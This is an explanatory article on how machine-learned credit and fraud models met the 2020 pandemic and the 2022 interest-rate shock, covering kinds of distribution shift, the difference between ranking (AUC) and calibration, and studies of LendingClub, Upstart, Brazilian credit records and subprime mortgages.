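# Machine-learned credit and fraud models in the pandemic and the 2022 rate shock

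## How learned credit and fraud models work, and the two economic shocks they met

A credit model estimates how likely a loan applicant is to stop repaying. A fraud model estimates how likely it is that the applicant is an impostor, has lied, or never intends to repay. For decades lenders built both from fairly simple statistics and hand-written rules. Since the 2010s many have turned to machine learning, in which a computer fits the scoring rule to a large set of past records and can use hundreds of facts about each applicant. These learned models work well only if the people and economy they meet next resemble those in the records. Between 2020 and 2023, two shocks broke that resemblance. The pandemic brought lockdowns and mass job losses, followed by very large government payments to households. Then came inflation and the fastest rise in interest rates in about forty years.

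Lenders already used learned models for important work by then. The Bank of England's *Machine learning in UK financial services* (2022), a survey it ran with the Financial Conduct Authority, found that 72% of responding firms used or were developing machine learning. Only 71 firms responded, mostly larger ones, and firms with machine learning to report were probably more likely to reply, so the industry-wide share may well have been lower. The firms also rated 34% of their machine-learning applications in credit as critical to that part of the business, a higher share than in any area except treasury.

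### One application, from form to funding

Suppose someone applies to an online lender for a three-year, $10,000 loan and enters a name, an address, an income and an employer. The lender pulls the person's credit file, the record of past borrowing that a credit bureau keeps.

The fraud check usually comes first. A fraud model compares the details on the form with other records and looks for warning signs, such as a phone number that appears on several other applications or a stated income that the bank data don't support. Most applications pass. The lender blocks the most suspicious ones, and it sends doubtful ones to staff for review or asks those applicants for documents.

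The next step is to estimate the default probability, the chance that the borrower stops repaying within a set period. Upstart, a Californian company that assesses borrowers online for banks and credit unions, described this step in a 2020 filing with the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator. Upstart was asking for a letter saying that the regulator's staff did not intend to act against it, so it had an incentive to present the model favorably, but it described the mechanics in concrete terms. One component estimates the risk of default and another the risk of early repayment, which reduces the interest a lender earns. The model assesses each combination of loan size and length separately, since a person may be able to repay $5,000 but not $20,000.

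The estimate then becomes a price. A stripped-down case is a one-year loan on which the lender recovers nothing after a default. If $p$ is the default probability and $c$ is what the lender pays for its own money, the lender breaks even at the interest rate $r$ that satisfies

$$(1-p)(1+r) = 1+c$$

If a lender's cost of money is 3% and the probability of default is 5%, the break-even interest rate is about 8.4%. Doubling the default probability to 10% raises the break-even rate to 14.4%. Raising the cost of money to 8% instead, with the default probability still at 5%, raises it to 13.7%, which is nearly as bad for the borrower.

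The interest rate needed to cover an applicant's risk also affects whether they get a loan. No loan on Upstart's platform could carry an annual rate above 35.99%, and the model declined applicants whose risk called for a higher rate than the lender's programme allowed. In the simple calculation above, a borrower reaches a 35.99% ceiling at a default probability of about 24% when funding costs 3%, and at about 21% when it costs 8%. Higher funding costs can therefore reduce lending even if the default forecasts don't change.

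The last step is funding the loan. Upstart matches the applicant to a lender that has funds available and whose rules the applicant meets, and that lender either keeps the loan or sells it to investors. For years, LendingClub, one of the largest US online lenders, relied on investors for funding. *Did Fintech Loans Default More During the COVID-19 Pandemic?* (Jagtiani, Lemieux and Goldstein, 2023) explains that a partner bank made the loans and investors chose among those listed on LendingClub's website. LendingClub took an upfront fee from the borrower and a service fee from the investors. Under that arrangement, investors lose more than the firm that built the model when the model is wrong.

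### Pools, vintages and cumulative losses

Investors who want thousands of loans at once often buy them through securitisation. An issuer pools loans and sells notes, a kind of bond, which are paid from the borrowers' repayments. The notes usually come in layers, and the lowest layer absorbs the first losses. Rating agencies forecast each pool's losses and then track how it performs, so securitised pools are one of the few places where an outsider can check a lender's forecasts against results.

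Such checks rely mainly on vintages and cumulative net loss. A vintage is all the loans made in the same period, followed together over time. Cumulative net loss is the share of a pool's original balance lost to default so far, after recoveries. If borrowers on a $100 million pool default on $9 million and the lender recovers $1 million, the cumulative net loss is 8%. Losses accumulate as loans age, so the figure means little without the loans' age, and 8% after one year is far worse than 8% after three.

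Upstart's record looked excellent by these measures when it wrote to the regulator. It reported that defaults since 2019 had been at or below the predicted level in every cohort. Losses on the pools it had securitised between June 2017 and September 2019 ran at about half what the rating agency Kroll had predicted, though all of those pools predated the pandemic.

### What the lender trains on, and when it finds out

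Credit models are trained on past loans and their outcomes. In 2020 Upstart's model used more than 800 variables, including education and employment history as well as the credit file, and Upstart had trained it on more than nine million repayment events. Training on individual repayments lets a lender learn something from loans that are still running. Learning a loan's full outcome takes the whole term of the loan, which was three to five years for LendingClub's borrowers.

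Lenders also learn about losses slowly. Under the definitions in the Federal Reserve's *Charge-Off and Delinquency Rates on Loans and Leases at Commercial Banks*, a loan is delinquent once it is 30 days past due. The bank charges it off, removing it from its books as a loss, later, generally at 120 days past due for instalment loans. Even a borrower who never makes a payment therefore takes about five months to appear as a loss, and most defaulters pay for a while first. Fraud can surface faster if an identity theft victim complains, but it may never be detected, because a borrower who never meant to pay looks much like one who couldn't. Lenders also don't learn how the applicants they rejected would have behaved.

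Upstart launched its loan platform in 2014, well into a long economic expansion. Although its training data included nine million repayments, they all came from good economic times, apart from a few months of the pandemic.

### How this differs from a scorecard

The older tool is the scorecard, which adds up points for a modest number of facts. Behind the points there is usually a logistic regression:

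$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = b_0 + b_1x_1 + \dots + b_kx_k$$

Here $p$ is again the default probability, the $x$'s are facts about the applicant, and the $b$'s are weights fitted to past loans. In the plain version, a given change in a fact shifts the result by the same amount for every applicant. Staff can read the weights directly and debate them.

Boosted trees, a common kind of learned model, drop that restriction. The computer fits a small decision tree, which sorts applicants by a few yes-or-no questions, then fits another to the errors the first one left, and so on for hundreds of rounds. The score is the sum of the trees' outputs. Such a model can take combinations of facts into account. For example, five recent credit enquiries may matter much more for a person with six months of credit history than for one with twenty years. But the model has no single weight for "recent enquiries" that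 anyone could inspect.

The distinction between scorecards and learned models is less sharp than the terms suggest. The Bank of England's survey excluded plain regression but counted regression that selects its own variables, or shrinks weak weights towards zero, as machine learning. Both scorecards and learned models are fitted to past data, so a change in the economy can make either less accurate. The benefit of more flexible models in ordinary times is also hard to measure from outside. Upstart reported that its model's improvement over random guessing was 4 to 8.8 times that of a traditional model, depending on the metric. But Upstart had built the traditional model itself, based on its own approximation of what a simpler lender would use.

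Lenders rarely publish their methods, which limits what outsiders can conclude about their models. Upstart names the kinds of data it uses and says its technique is machine learning, but doesn't publish the details. LendingClub assigned each loan a grade from A to G, and Jagtiani and colleagues could study how the graded loans performed but not how LendingClub set the grades. They describe the grades as a proprietary measure that uses "alternative data", meaning information beyond the traditional credit score, the loan amount and current delinquencies. If such grades hold up in a crisis, the results alone can't show whether the algorithm or the extra data is responsible.

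### 2020 and 2021: a recession in which defaults fell

The first shock was a severe recession that officially lasted only two months in the US, from February to April 2020. In a Federal Reserve household survey cited by Jagtiani and colleagues, 13% of all adults, and 20% of those who had been working, lost a job or were furloughed between March and the beginning of April. The unemployment rate reached 14.8% in April.

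Lenders braced for a wave of defaults. LendingClub tightened its lending criteria, raised rates on new loans and laid off 30% of its workforce. At the end of that year, its delinquency rates were below their historical average.

Public money explains much of this. Congress extended and supplemented unemployment benefits and sent most households direct payments, the largest of which was $1,400 a person. The share of US adults who said they would cover an unexpected $400 bill with cash or its equivalent rose from 64% in early April 2020 to 70% in July. Many lenders let borrowers pause payments, and credit files generally still showed paused loans as up to date, so some of the improvement came from how loans were reported. Britain took similar measures. From March 2020 its furlough scheme covered 80% of wages, up to a monthly cap, for staff whom employers kept on but had no work for, and lenders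 offered payment holidays on mortgages, cards and personal loans.

The share of consumer loans at US commercial banks that were delinquent fell from 2.46% in the first quarter of 2020 to 1.69% a year later, and kept falling. The unadjusted version of the series, the Federal Reserve's *Delinquency Rate on Consumer Loans, All Commercial Banks*, reached 1.45% in the second quarter of 2021, the lowest since it began in 1987. In the previous recession the same rate had climbed to 4.77%.

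The extra US federal unemployment benefits ended in early September 2021, and the British furlough scheme closed at the end of that month.

### 2022 and 2023: dearer money, and defaults that rose while jobs were plentiful

Inflation was already climbing, and it peaked at 9.1% in the United States in June 2022 and at 11.1% in Britain that October. The Federal Reserve raised its policy rate from 0–0.25% at the start of 2022 to 4.25–4.5% by the end of the year, according to the New York Fed's *Open Market Operations During 2022*. The range was 5–5.25% by June 2023, according to *Part 2* (2023), the monetary-policy chapter of the Federal Reserve's report to Congress, and one more rise followed in July. The Bank of England began raising its rate from 0.1% in December 2021 and reached a peak of 5.25% in August 2023, with the increase announced in *Bank Rate increased to 5.25%* (2023).

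A borrower with a fixed-rate personal loan had the same monthly payment as before, but food, fuel and rent took more of their pay, and any new borrowing cost more. Funding costs for lenders and investors rose almost at once.

The Federal Reserve's delinquency and charge-off rates for consumer loans at banks both began to rise. The delinquency rates in the table below are not seasonally adjusted, so they differ by a few hundredths of a percentage point from those above. The charge-off rates are seasonally adjusted, annualised and net of recoveries.

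| Quarter | Delinquent | Charged off |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 Q1 | 2.43% | 2.28% |
| 2021 Q2 | 1.45% | 1.22% |
| 2021 Q4 | 1.64% | 0.91% |
| 2022 Q4 | 2.20% | 1.63% |
| 2023 Q4 | 2.77% | 2.63% |
| 2024 Q4 | 2.93% | 2.97% |

Charge-offs reached their low two quarters after delinquencies did. At the end of 2021, a lender watching only its realised losses would have seen the lowest charge-off rate in the table while late payments were already rising slowly. The low point in delinquencies was unusual, and so was the speed of the rise that followed, with the rate nearly doubling in two and a half years. The 2.77% it reached, however, is close to what banks reported in 2005 and 2012.

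Unemployment rose sharply in 2020, but defaults fell. Defaults then rose in 2022 and 2023, although the Federal Reserve was describing the labour market as very tight. A lender that expected defaults to follow unemployment, based on the 2008 crisis, would have predicted the wrong direction both times.

Since then delinquencies have levelled off. According to the Federal Reserve, the seasonally adjusted delinquency rate averaged 2.72% in both 2024 and 2025 and was 2.64% in the first quarter of 2026. In the third quarter of 2026, 5% of all household debt, including mortgages and student loans, was in some form of trouble, which *NY Fed finds troubled debt levels ticked up in third quarter* (Derby, 2026) describes as consistent with conditions before the pandemic. Interest rates fell after 2023 but have recently started to rise again. The Federal Reserve raised rates in September 2026 for the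 first time in three years (CBS News, *Federal Reserve holds interest rates steady even as inflation remains high*, 2026), and the Bank of England raised its rate to 4% in November (Popowicz, *Bank of England makes first rate hike since 2023*, 2026).

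## Which relationships changed: three kinds of distribution shift

The delinquency rate on US consumer loans nearly doubled between mid-2021 and the end of 2023, but a lender can't tell from an overall rate why its own forecasts were off. Riskier people may have been applying, everyone may have been finding it harder to repay, or only some people may have been. Each of these is a distribution shift, a difference between a model's training data and the data it is used on. They need different fixes, and only some change which borrowers are the riskiest.

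Let $X$ stand for the facts about an applicant that the model uses, such as income and credit score, and let $Y$ be 1 if the applicant defaults and 0 otherwise. $P(X)$ is the mix of applicants, and $P(Y)$ gives the overall default rate. A credit model estimates $P(Y\mid X)$, the default risk of an applicant with particular facts. $P(X\mid Y)$ is the distribution of those facts among defaulters and among repayers.

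In **covariate shift**, $P(X)$ changes and $P(Y\mid X)$ stays the same. When LendingClub tightened its criteria in 2020, its mix of new borrowers became safer. This would have been pure covariate shift if people with the same credit file had remained exactly as risky as before. Under covariate shift, a model that was accurate for each kind of applicant stays accurate, although the lender's overall default rate changes. The model can still make poor predictions if the new applicants are of a kind that was rare in the training data.

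In **label shift**, $P(Y)$ changes and $P(X\mid Y)$ stays the same. For example, more people default, but the spread of incomes and credit scores among defaulters is the same as before, and so is the spread among repayers. The price rises of 2022 would have caused label shift if they had raised every household's risk of default by the same proportion.

In **concept drift**, $P(Y\mid X)$ itself changes. US prices rose 9.1% in the year to June 2022, so an income of $50,000 bought about 8% less than it had a year earlier. A household reporting the same income on a loan application therefore had less to spare for payments.

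Polo, Izbicki and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Framework for Dataset Shift Diagnostics*, point out that the right repair depends on the kind of shift. For covariate shift, a lender can refit the model with more weight on old loans whose borrowers resemble the new applicants. For label shift, it can rescale the model's probabilities. Both repairs can work before the lender knows how each new loan turned out, but for concept drift it usually has to wait for those outcomes.

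### Label shift multiplies everyone's odds by the same number

The rescaling for label shift is simple, and it comes from Bayes' rule. It is easiest to follow in odds, the chance of default divided by the chance of repayment. If $\pi$ is the overall default rate, the odds for an applicant with characteristics $x$ are

$$\frac{P(Y=1\mid X=x)}{P(Y=0\mid X=x)}=\frac{P(X=x\mid Y=1)}{P(X=x\mid Y=0)}\times\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

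The first factor on the right measures how much more common these characteristics are among defaulters than among repayers. Under label shift that factor can't change, by definition. Only the default rate changes, from $\pi$ to $\pi'$. Dividing the new odds by the old ones gives

$$\frac{\text{new odds}}{\text{old odds}}=\frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}=k$$

The applicant's characteristics have dropped out, so $k$ is the same for everybody.

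If the rise in US consumer delinquencies from 1.45% to 2.77% had been pure label shift, and if we treat delinquency as default, then $k$, the factor that multiplies each borrower's odds of default, would be about 1.94. A borrower with a 1% chance of default would move to 1.9%, one at 10% to 17.7%, and one at 40% to 56.3%. The proportional increases differ, but the borrowers' ranking doesn't change, so a lender that funds its safest thousand applicants would pick the same thousand as before.

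A lender that sets prices from the probabilities has a bigger problem. In the earlier example of a one-year loan with a 3% funding cost, raising the default risk from 10% to 17.7% raises the break-even interest rate from 14.4% to about 25%. So a model can still rank borrowers well while its calibration, the match between predicted and actual default rates, gets much worse. In a logistic regression, adding $\ln k$, here 0.66, to the constant $b_0$ fully corrects the probabilities, with no change to the other weights.

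Pure label shift probably never happens in lending. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring*, argue that it arises only where the outcome causes the characteristics. The standard example is medicine, where a disease causes symptoms, so an outbreak means more patients with the usual symptoms. In lending, causation runs the other way, from a borrower's circumstances to default. There's no particular reason for a recession to multiply every borrower's odds of default by the same number. Label shift is still a useful benchmark because it identifies the part of a change that a lender could fix with one constant.

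### Concept drift can change the order

In a hypothetical example, a restaurant worker and an office worker each have a 5% probability of default in normal times, and a third borrower with a secure job has an 8% probability. A lockdown then closes the restaurants, which raises the restaurant worker's probability to 15% and leaves the other two unchanged. The restaurant worker's odds of default have more than tripled and now exceed those of the third borrower, who used to be the riskiest of the three. No single multiplier could correct the scores in a case like this, because the borrowers' risks have changed relative to one another.

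If the model doesn't use occupation, its inputs for the two workers may be identical, and it will then give them the same score whatever happens. If it does use occupation, it applies a weight learned when restaurants were open. Either way, the lender needs data on how restaurant workers repay during a lockdown, and in March 2020 it had none.

Begicheva and Zaytsev (2021), in *Bank transactions embeddings help to uncover current macroeconomics*, give the example of a borrower whom a model rated as good, but who then lost a job because of COVID-19 and defaulted. They assert that credit models suffered in this way, but don't measure it. One such default doesn't establish drift, because even when a model is perfectly accurate, some borrowers it rates as good will lose their jobs. A model has drifted only if borrowers with the same characteristics now default more or less often than they used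 to.

The definitions also overlap. In the label-shift example, the risk for a borrower with the same credit file rose from 10% to 17.7%. That is a change in $P(Y\mid X)$, so it also counts as concept drift. Polo and colleagues note that label shift in general brings changes in both $X$ and $Y\mid X$. For a lender, how borrowers' odds change matters more in practice than which definition applies.

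| Kind of shift | What stays the same | Multiplier on a borrower's odds |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | $P(Y\mid X)$ | 1 for everyone |
| Label shift | $P(X\mid Y)$ | the same $k$ for everyone |
| Other concept drift | nothing need stay the same | can differ between borrowers |

### Credit records in Brazil before and after February 2020

Few researchers have had the data to separate these shifts during the pandemic. Polo and colleagues separated them using records from the Brazilian data lab of Experian, a credit bureau. The records covered a million Brazilians monthly from August 2019 to May 2020. The outcome to predict was whether a person would fall 30 days behind on a debt in the following three months, a milder event than default. The researchers drew 20,000 records at random from each month and kept the five most important variables from a credit risk model. These concerned punctuality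 in paying card bills, the number of active credit contracts and the sums of money involved.

To measure how far two batches of records differ, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. Estimating it directly is hard with several variables, so they mixed the earlier and later records and trained CatBoost, a boosted-tree program, to tell which batch each record came from. If the program can't do better than chance, the batches are alike. If the batches are of equal size and the program rates a record as three times as likely to come from the later batch as from the earlier one, records of that kind are about three times as common in the later batch. The average logarithm of these ratios, taken over later records held back from training, estimates the divergence.

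The total divergence splits in two ways:

$$\mathrm{KL}_{X,Y}=\mathrm{KL}_{X}+\mathrm{KL}_{Y\mid X}=\mathrm{KL}_{X\mid Y}+\mathrm{KL}_{Y}$$

Polo and colleagues could therefore estimate the total and the change in $X$, then subtract the second from the first to get the change in $Y\mid X$. On a chart, the change in $Y\mid X$ is the gap between the curves for the total and for $X$. Likewise, the gap between the curves for the total and for $X\mid Y$ is the change in the overall rate of late payment.

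The total, $X$ and $X\mid Y$ curves all climbed from the start, well before the pandemic. This didn't surprise Polo and colleagues, since the variables describe how people use credit, which varies with holidays, inflation and interest rates. The curves separated from February 2020, when a larger share of the total shift began to come from changes in the rate of late payment and in the risk attached to given characteristics. Each record's outcome covers the following three months, so the February records are the first whose outcomes fall mainly in the pandemic.

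Polo and colleagues speculate that relief was responsible, as banks and credit bureaus gave people longer to pay and lowered interest rates, but they didn't test this. The divergence can't show whether repayment improved, because a rise in late payments can produce the same value as a fall. The model has only five variables, so a change in something it omits, such as people's savings, would also appear as a change in $Y\mid X$.

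Still, the part of the shift that involves outcomes grew in importance after February, and a lender that monitored only its applications would have missed it. The result therefore fits poorly with the idea that the pandemic merely changed lenders' mix of customers, which was changing anyway.

### When lenders change the data

In 1976 Robert Lucas argued that patterns in economic data come partly from decisions people made under the policies of the time. When the policy changes, people decide differently, so a model fitted to the old pattern poorly predicts the effects of the new policy. This argument, known as the Lucas critique, applies to anyone whose decisions shape the data, including lenders.

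Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009), in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, applied it to US subprime mortgages, which are home loans to people with weak credit. They use the term soft information for what a loan officer can learn from an interview but an outsider can't verify, for instance that the applicant's job is at risk. Hard information includes the credit score and the loan-to-value ratio, which is the size of the loan as a share of the home's value.

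A lender that keeps its loans has reason to pay for soft information, such as what a loan officer learns in an interview. When it sells the loans instead, investors can price only what they can verify, so the lender gains little from the interview and stops collecting that information. People whom the loan officer would have turned away now get loans, and on paper they look the same as earlier borrowers. The risk at a given credit score rises, although neither the score nor the economy has changed.

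Lenders securitised about 30% of new subprime mortgages in 1997 and almost 85% in 2006. Over the same years, the share of variation in interest rates explained by credit score and loan-to-value ratio rose from about 3% to almost half, as one would expect if lenders had stopped using other information. *The failure of models that predict failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015) also reported that a loan's interest rate became a worse predictor of default as securitisation grew.

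In the 2009 working paper's main test, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to loans made from 1997 to 2000, when securitisation was less common, and used it to predict defaults within two years on loans made from 2001 to 2006. The model predicted too few defaults in every year. Of the loans made in 2004, 13.9% defaulted, and the average forecast was 7.8 percentage points too low.

House prices are the obvious alternative explanation, at least for the later loans. National prices didn't show a two-year fall until August 2007, too late to explain the 2004 result. For 2005 and 2006, the researchers refitted the model on all earlier years, then added the actual change in each state's house prices over the next two years, which no lender could have known in advance. The table shows how far the average forecast fell short, in percentage points.

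| Year of loan | Fitted on 1997–2000 | Refitted on all earlier years | With later house prices added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 14.7 | 8.3 | 4.9 |
| 2006 | 25.5 | 15.1 | 6.1 |

More recent data and perfect knowledge of house prices removed most of the error but left a sizeable amount. The errors were largest for borrowers with low credit scores and high loan-to-value ratios, for whom an interview should matter most. From 2003 on, they were also larger for borrowers who had supplied little documentation. As a check, the researchers repeated the exercise within the early period, on low-documentation loans from 1999 and 2000, and found an average error near zero.

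The model's predictions also became worse at explaining who defaulted. A standard measure of fit fell from 7% in the original data to about 3% for 2001 loans and 1% for 2006 loans. This suggests that risk had not just risen uniformly, and that the model's ranking of borrowers had become less reliable as well as its estimates of how likely they were to default.

Kiefer and Mayock (2020), in *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, doubt that securitisation is the main reason. Using millions of US mortgages made between 2004 and 2016, they trained a model on each year's loans and tested it on every other year's. A logistic regression trained on 2006 loans underpredicted defaults on 2007 loans by 37% for house purchases and 52% for refinancing. But large errors also turned up after 2008, when the private securitisation market that Rajan and colleagues studied had nearly vanished. A model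 trained on 2009 loans overpredicted defaults on 2015 purchase loans by 42%, even when given the actual later house prices, interest rates and unemployment.

Their explanation is that facts on an application are stand-ins for later events. A borrower with a small down payment gets into trouble if the home's price falls below the debt, perhaps together with a lost job. Few borrowers reach that point when prices are rising, so the down payment hardly matters then, but it matters a lot when prices fall. The relationship between the application and default can therefore change with the economy, even if the relationship between those later events and default stays the same and no lender changes its behaviour.

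Kiefer and Mayock estimate that, among 2007 purchase loans, borrowing more than 99% of a home's value went with a default risk roughly 18 percentage points higher than borrowing less than 60%. For 2016 loans, the difference was 0.9 points. Part of this drop reflects the fall in the overall default rate from 11.79% to 1.81%, because when everyone's odds of default shrink by the same factor, gaps in percentage points shrink too. On a rough calculation, label shift alone would have cut the 18-point gap to about 3 points. The further fall to 0.9 is better evidence that the relationship between small down payments and default had changed.

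A more flexible model didn't solve the problem. Kiefer and Mayock also tried a random forest, a learned model in which many decision trees vote, and its forecasts were typically worse than the logistic regression's. But the comparison put the forest at a disadvantage, because it was limited to a yes-or-no classification of each loan, with a cutoff tuned on 2004 loans, while the regression could produce probabilities. The result casts doubt on the idea that flexibility protects a model from drift, but it doesn't establish that learned models drift more.

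### Stimulus cheques don't fit one category

The US government's payments to households in 2020 and 2021 are hard to classify this way. Suppose that before the pandemic, 10% of applicants with $600 in the bank later defaulted, compared with 4% of those with $2,000, and that everyone then received $1,400.

Stimulus cheques raise the bank balances on applications, so the mix of applicants changes, as in covariate shift. The model would still work if a $2,000 balance still meant a 4% risk of default. But the applicants who now have $2,000 used to have $600. Suppose the cheque cuts their risk from 10% to 7%. The model predicts 4%, so it underestimates their risk even though defaults have fallen. This change in the relationship between balance and risk is concept drift, and it may reverse once the applicants have spent the money.

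The overall default rate has also fallen, but this is probably not pure label shift. Pure label shift would require the cheque to cut everyone's odds of default by the same factor, and $1,400 presumably helps someone with $600 more than someone with $20,000.

The kind of shift also depends on which variables the lender records. If the lender knew each applicant's balance before the $1,400 government payment, and whether the payment had arrived, it could distinguish someone with $600 plus the payment from an ordinary applicant with $2,000. Much of the concept drift would then become covariate shift, with a new kind of applicant appearing in large numbers. This would describe the change more accurately, but it wouldn't forecast repayment. Upstart, for example, had no earlier loans from which to learn how people repay after the government sends them $1,400.

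## Ranking borrowers correctly versus predicting how many will default

Under label shift, a credit model still ranks borrowers correctly but mispredicts how many will default. Most public claims that learned models kept working between 2020 and 2022 are about ranking.

### AUC measures the ranking

The usual measure of ranking accuracy is the AUC, short for "area under the curve". Pick one borrower at random from those who defaulted and one from those who repaid. The AUC is the probability that the model gave the defaulter the higher risk score, with ties counting as half:

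$$\mathrm{AUC}=P(s_D>s_R)+\tfrac{1}{2}P(s_D=s_R)$$

Here $s_D$ is the defaulter's score and $s_R$ is the repayer's. Guessing at random gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Suppose a lender has made 3,000 one-year loans, 1,000 in each of three grades with default probabilities of 4%, 10% and 20%. If those probabilities are right, 340 borrowers default and 2,660 repay, which makes 904,400 pairs of one defaulter and one repayer. The defaulter is in the riskier grade in 468,000 pairs, and both are in the same grade in 288,400. Counting each tie as half gives a total of 612,200, or 0.677 of all pairs, which is the AUC.

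The AUC also depends on which borrowers are in the sample. If this lender stops lending to the riskiest grade, the AUC drops to 0.615 because the remaining borrowers are more alike and therefore harder to rank. The model hasn't changed, and its estimates for those borrowers are as good as before. Many lenders tightened their criteria around 2020, so a change in AUC over those years can reflect a change in borrowers.

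### Calibration measures the probabilities

A model is calibrated if, among all the borrowers to whom it gives a default probability $p$, a share $p$ default. Few borrowers have exactly the same estimate, so analysts check this in groups. They sort the loans by predicted probability, cut the list into ten or twenty groups, and compare the average prediction in each group with the share that defaulted. The expected calibration error is the average gap:

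$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_j \frac{n_j}{n}\,\lvert \bar p_j-\bar y_j\rvert$$

Here $n$ is the total number of loans, $n_j$ is the number in group $j$, $\bar p_j$ is the average prediction for that group, and $\bar y_j$ is the share of its loans that defaulted.

A second check uses a logistic regression to relate actual outcomes to the model's own log-odds:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{default})}{1-P(\text{default})}=a+b\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

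A well-calibrated model has an intercept $a$ of 0 and a slope $b$ of 1. A positive intercept with a slope of 1 means the model understates every borrower's odds of default by the same factor. A slope below 1 means the model's predictions are too spread out, too high for risky borrowers and too low for safe ones.

Calibration alone isn't enough either. A model that gave all 3,000 borrowers a default probability of 11.3% would be calibrated overall, since 340 of them default, but its AUC would be 0.5.

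### Correct order, wrong prices

Suppose the economy worsens and every borrower's odds of default double. A 4% probability of default means odds of 1 to 24, which become 1 to 12, or 7.7%. Likewise, 10% becomes 18.2% and 20% becomes 33.3%.

The grades are still in the right order, and the AUC is almost unchanged at 0.680. But the expected calibration error rises from zero to 8.4 percentage points. The calibration slope is still 1, and the intercept is 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2.

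The AUC barely moves because it compares defaulters with repayers regardless of how many there are of each. *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (2024), a paper on medical prediction, proves that ranking accuracy stays the same under pure label shift. The AUC shifts slightly in the lending example because the fixed number of loans in each grade means it isn't quite pure label shift. The paper also proves that a perfectly calibrated model stays calibrated under covariate shift, unless it is applied to kinds of people absent from its training data.

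The lender in the example set its interest rates before the odds doubled. With a funding cost of 3% and nothing recovered after a default, the break-even formula gives the rates in the third column below.

| Predicted default rate | Actual default rate | Interest rate charged | Loss per $10,000 loan | Interest rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 7.7% | 7.3% | $396 | 11.6% |
| 10% | 18.2% | 14.4% | $936 | 25.9% |
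| 20% | 33.3% | 28.8% | $1,717 | 54.5% |

In the middle grade, for instance, 81.8% of borrowers repay $11,444 each, so the lender receives an average of $9,364 on a loan that cost it $10,300 to fund. Across all 3,000 loans, it loses about $3 million on $30 million lent. A profit margin of two percentage points on every rate wouldn't have prevented a loss even in the safest grade.

Calibration affects who gets a loan as well as the interest rate. The miscalibrated lender approves applicants in the riskiest grade at 28.8%. With correct probabilities, that grade would need a rate of 54.5%, so a lender with a ceiling of about 36% would reject all of them.

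### LendingClub's grades in the pandemic

Jagtiani and colleagues tested whether LendingClub's grades, which run from A (safest) to G (riskiest), ranked borrowers as accurately during the pandemic as before. They compared the grades with FICO scores, the best-known US credit scores.

They ran the same logistic regressions on two sets of loans. The larger set had 2.53 million loans from 2014 to 2019, and the outcome was whether the borrower fell at least 60 days behind within 24 months of taking out the loan. The smaller set was the 1.02 million of these that were still running in March 2020. For those, the outcome was whether the borrower fell 60 days behind between then and November 2021. LendingClub had graded all of these loans before the pandemic began.

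The table converts regression coefficients into odds ratios. For example, the odds that a G-rated borrower fell behind in the first 24 months were 15.4 times those of an A-rated borrower. The FICO figures come from a separate regression that leaves out the grades.

| Group | Odds, first 24 months | Odds, March 2020 to November 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Grade A | 1 | 1 |
| Grade B | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| Grade C | 3.9 | 3.0 |
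| Grade D | 6.1 | 4.1 |
| Grade E | 8.7 | 4.7 |
| Grade F | 12.3 | 6.2 |
| Grade G | 15.4 | 7.1 |
| FICO 760 or above | 1 | 1 |
| FICO 720–759 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| FICO 680–719 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| FICO below 680 | 3.0 | 2.3 |

Every grade and every FICO band remained correctly ranked by risk during the pandemic. On the larger dataset, the AUC was 67.77% for the grades and 60.07% for FICO bands combined with local economic data such as unemployment and house prices. Both regressions also included the year of the loan. Combining all these variables raised the AUC only slightly above that of the grades. Jagtiani and colleagues describe the AUCs for the pandemic period as slightly lower, with the grades still ahead. They conclude that the grades continued to perform well, and they kept that conclusion in the version published in the *Journal of Credit Risk*.

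The gap between the best and worst grades shrank by more than half, from 15.4 to 7.1. The two columns aren't directly comparable, so this doesn't necessarily mean that the grades had become less informative. Loans still running in March 2020 had already lasted months or years, and the weakest borrowers tend to drop out first. Only about 65% of the G-rated loans from 2019 were still running by then, compared with about 90% of the A-rated ones. The first column doesn't reflect only normal times either, because the first 24 months of a 2019 loan run into 2020 and 2021.

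LendingClub had also almost stopped making its riskiest loans. Of 518,107 loans in 2019, only 36 were F-rated and 17 were G-rated. As the three-grade example showed, removing the riskiest borrowers lowers the AUC by itself, so its slight fall during the pandemic needn't mean the grades had got worse.

### What the LendingClub study can't settle

The study tested the grades in a period when defaults fell despite a weak economy. Among LendingClub borrowers with FICO scores below 680, the annual default rate peaked at 8% in 2017 and was 5% or less in 2020 and 2021. Local unemployment helped to predict late payment in the larger set but not during the pandemic, probably because of the extra unemployment benefits. The results therefore don't show how well the grades rank borrowers when defaults surge. They also don't cover the 2022 rate shock, because the data stop in November 2021, before the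 Federal Reserve began raising rates.

The study also doesn't test calibration. Its regressions estimate each grade's risk from what borrowers did in the pandemic, without using LendingClub's own predicted default rates. If LendingClub had forecast twice as many defaults in every grade as occurred, the table above would be the same.

Another problem is that the sample contains only people who got loans, which makes FICO scores look less useful than they would across all applicants. LendingClub would normally lend to someone with a score of 640 only if other information about that person was reassuring, so an approved borrower with a low score is safer than a typical person with that score. The selection also makes LendingClub's grades look less useful, because the study leaves out applicants whom LendingClub considered too risky for any grade. It's hard to tell from approved loans alone which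 measure is affected more.

Jagtiani and colleagues also compared the loans with credit cards. In the pandemic, 5.83% of the LendingClub loans fell 60 days behind, compared with 6.87% of cards from the same years. But 44.5% of the cards belonged to people with scores below 680, compared with 24.6% of the loans, so the overall rates are weak evidence of the quality of the grading. Among people with scores below 680, about 8.5% of loans from 2019 fell behind, compared with more than 16% of cards. The comparison uses different credit scores for the two products, and it again depends on whom LendingClub chose to approve.

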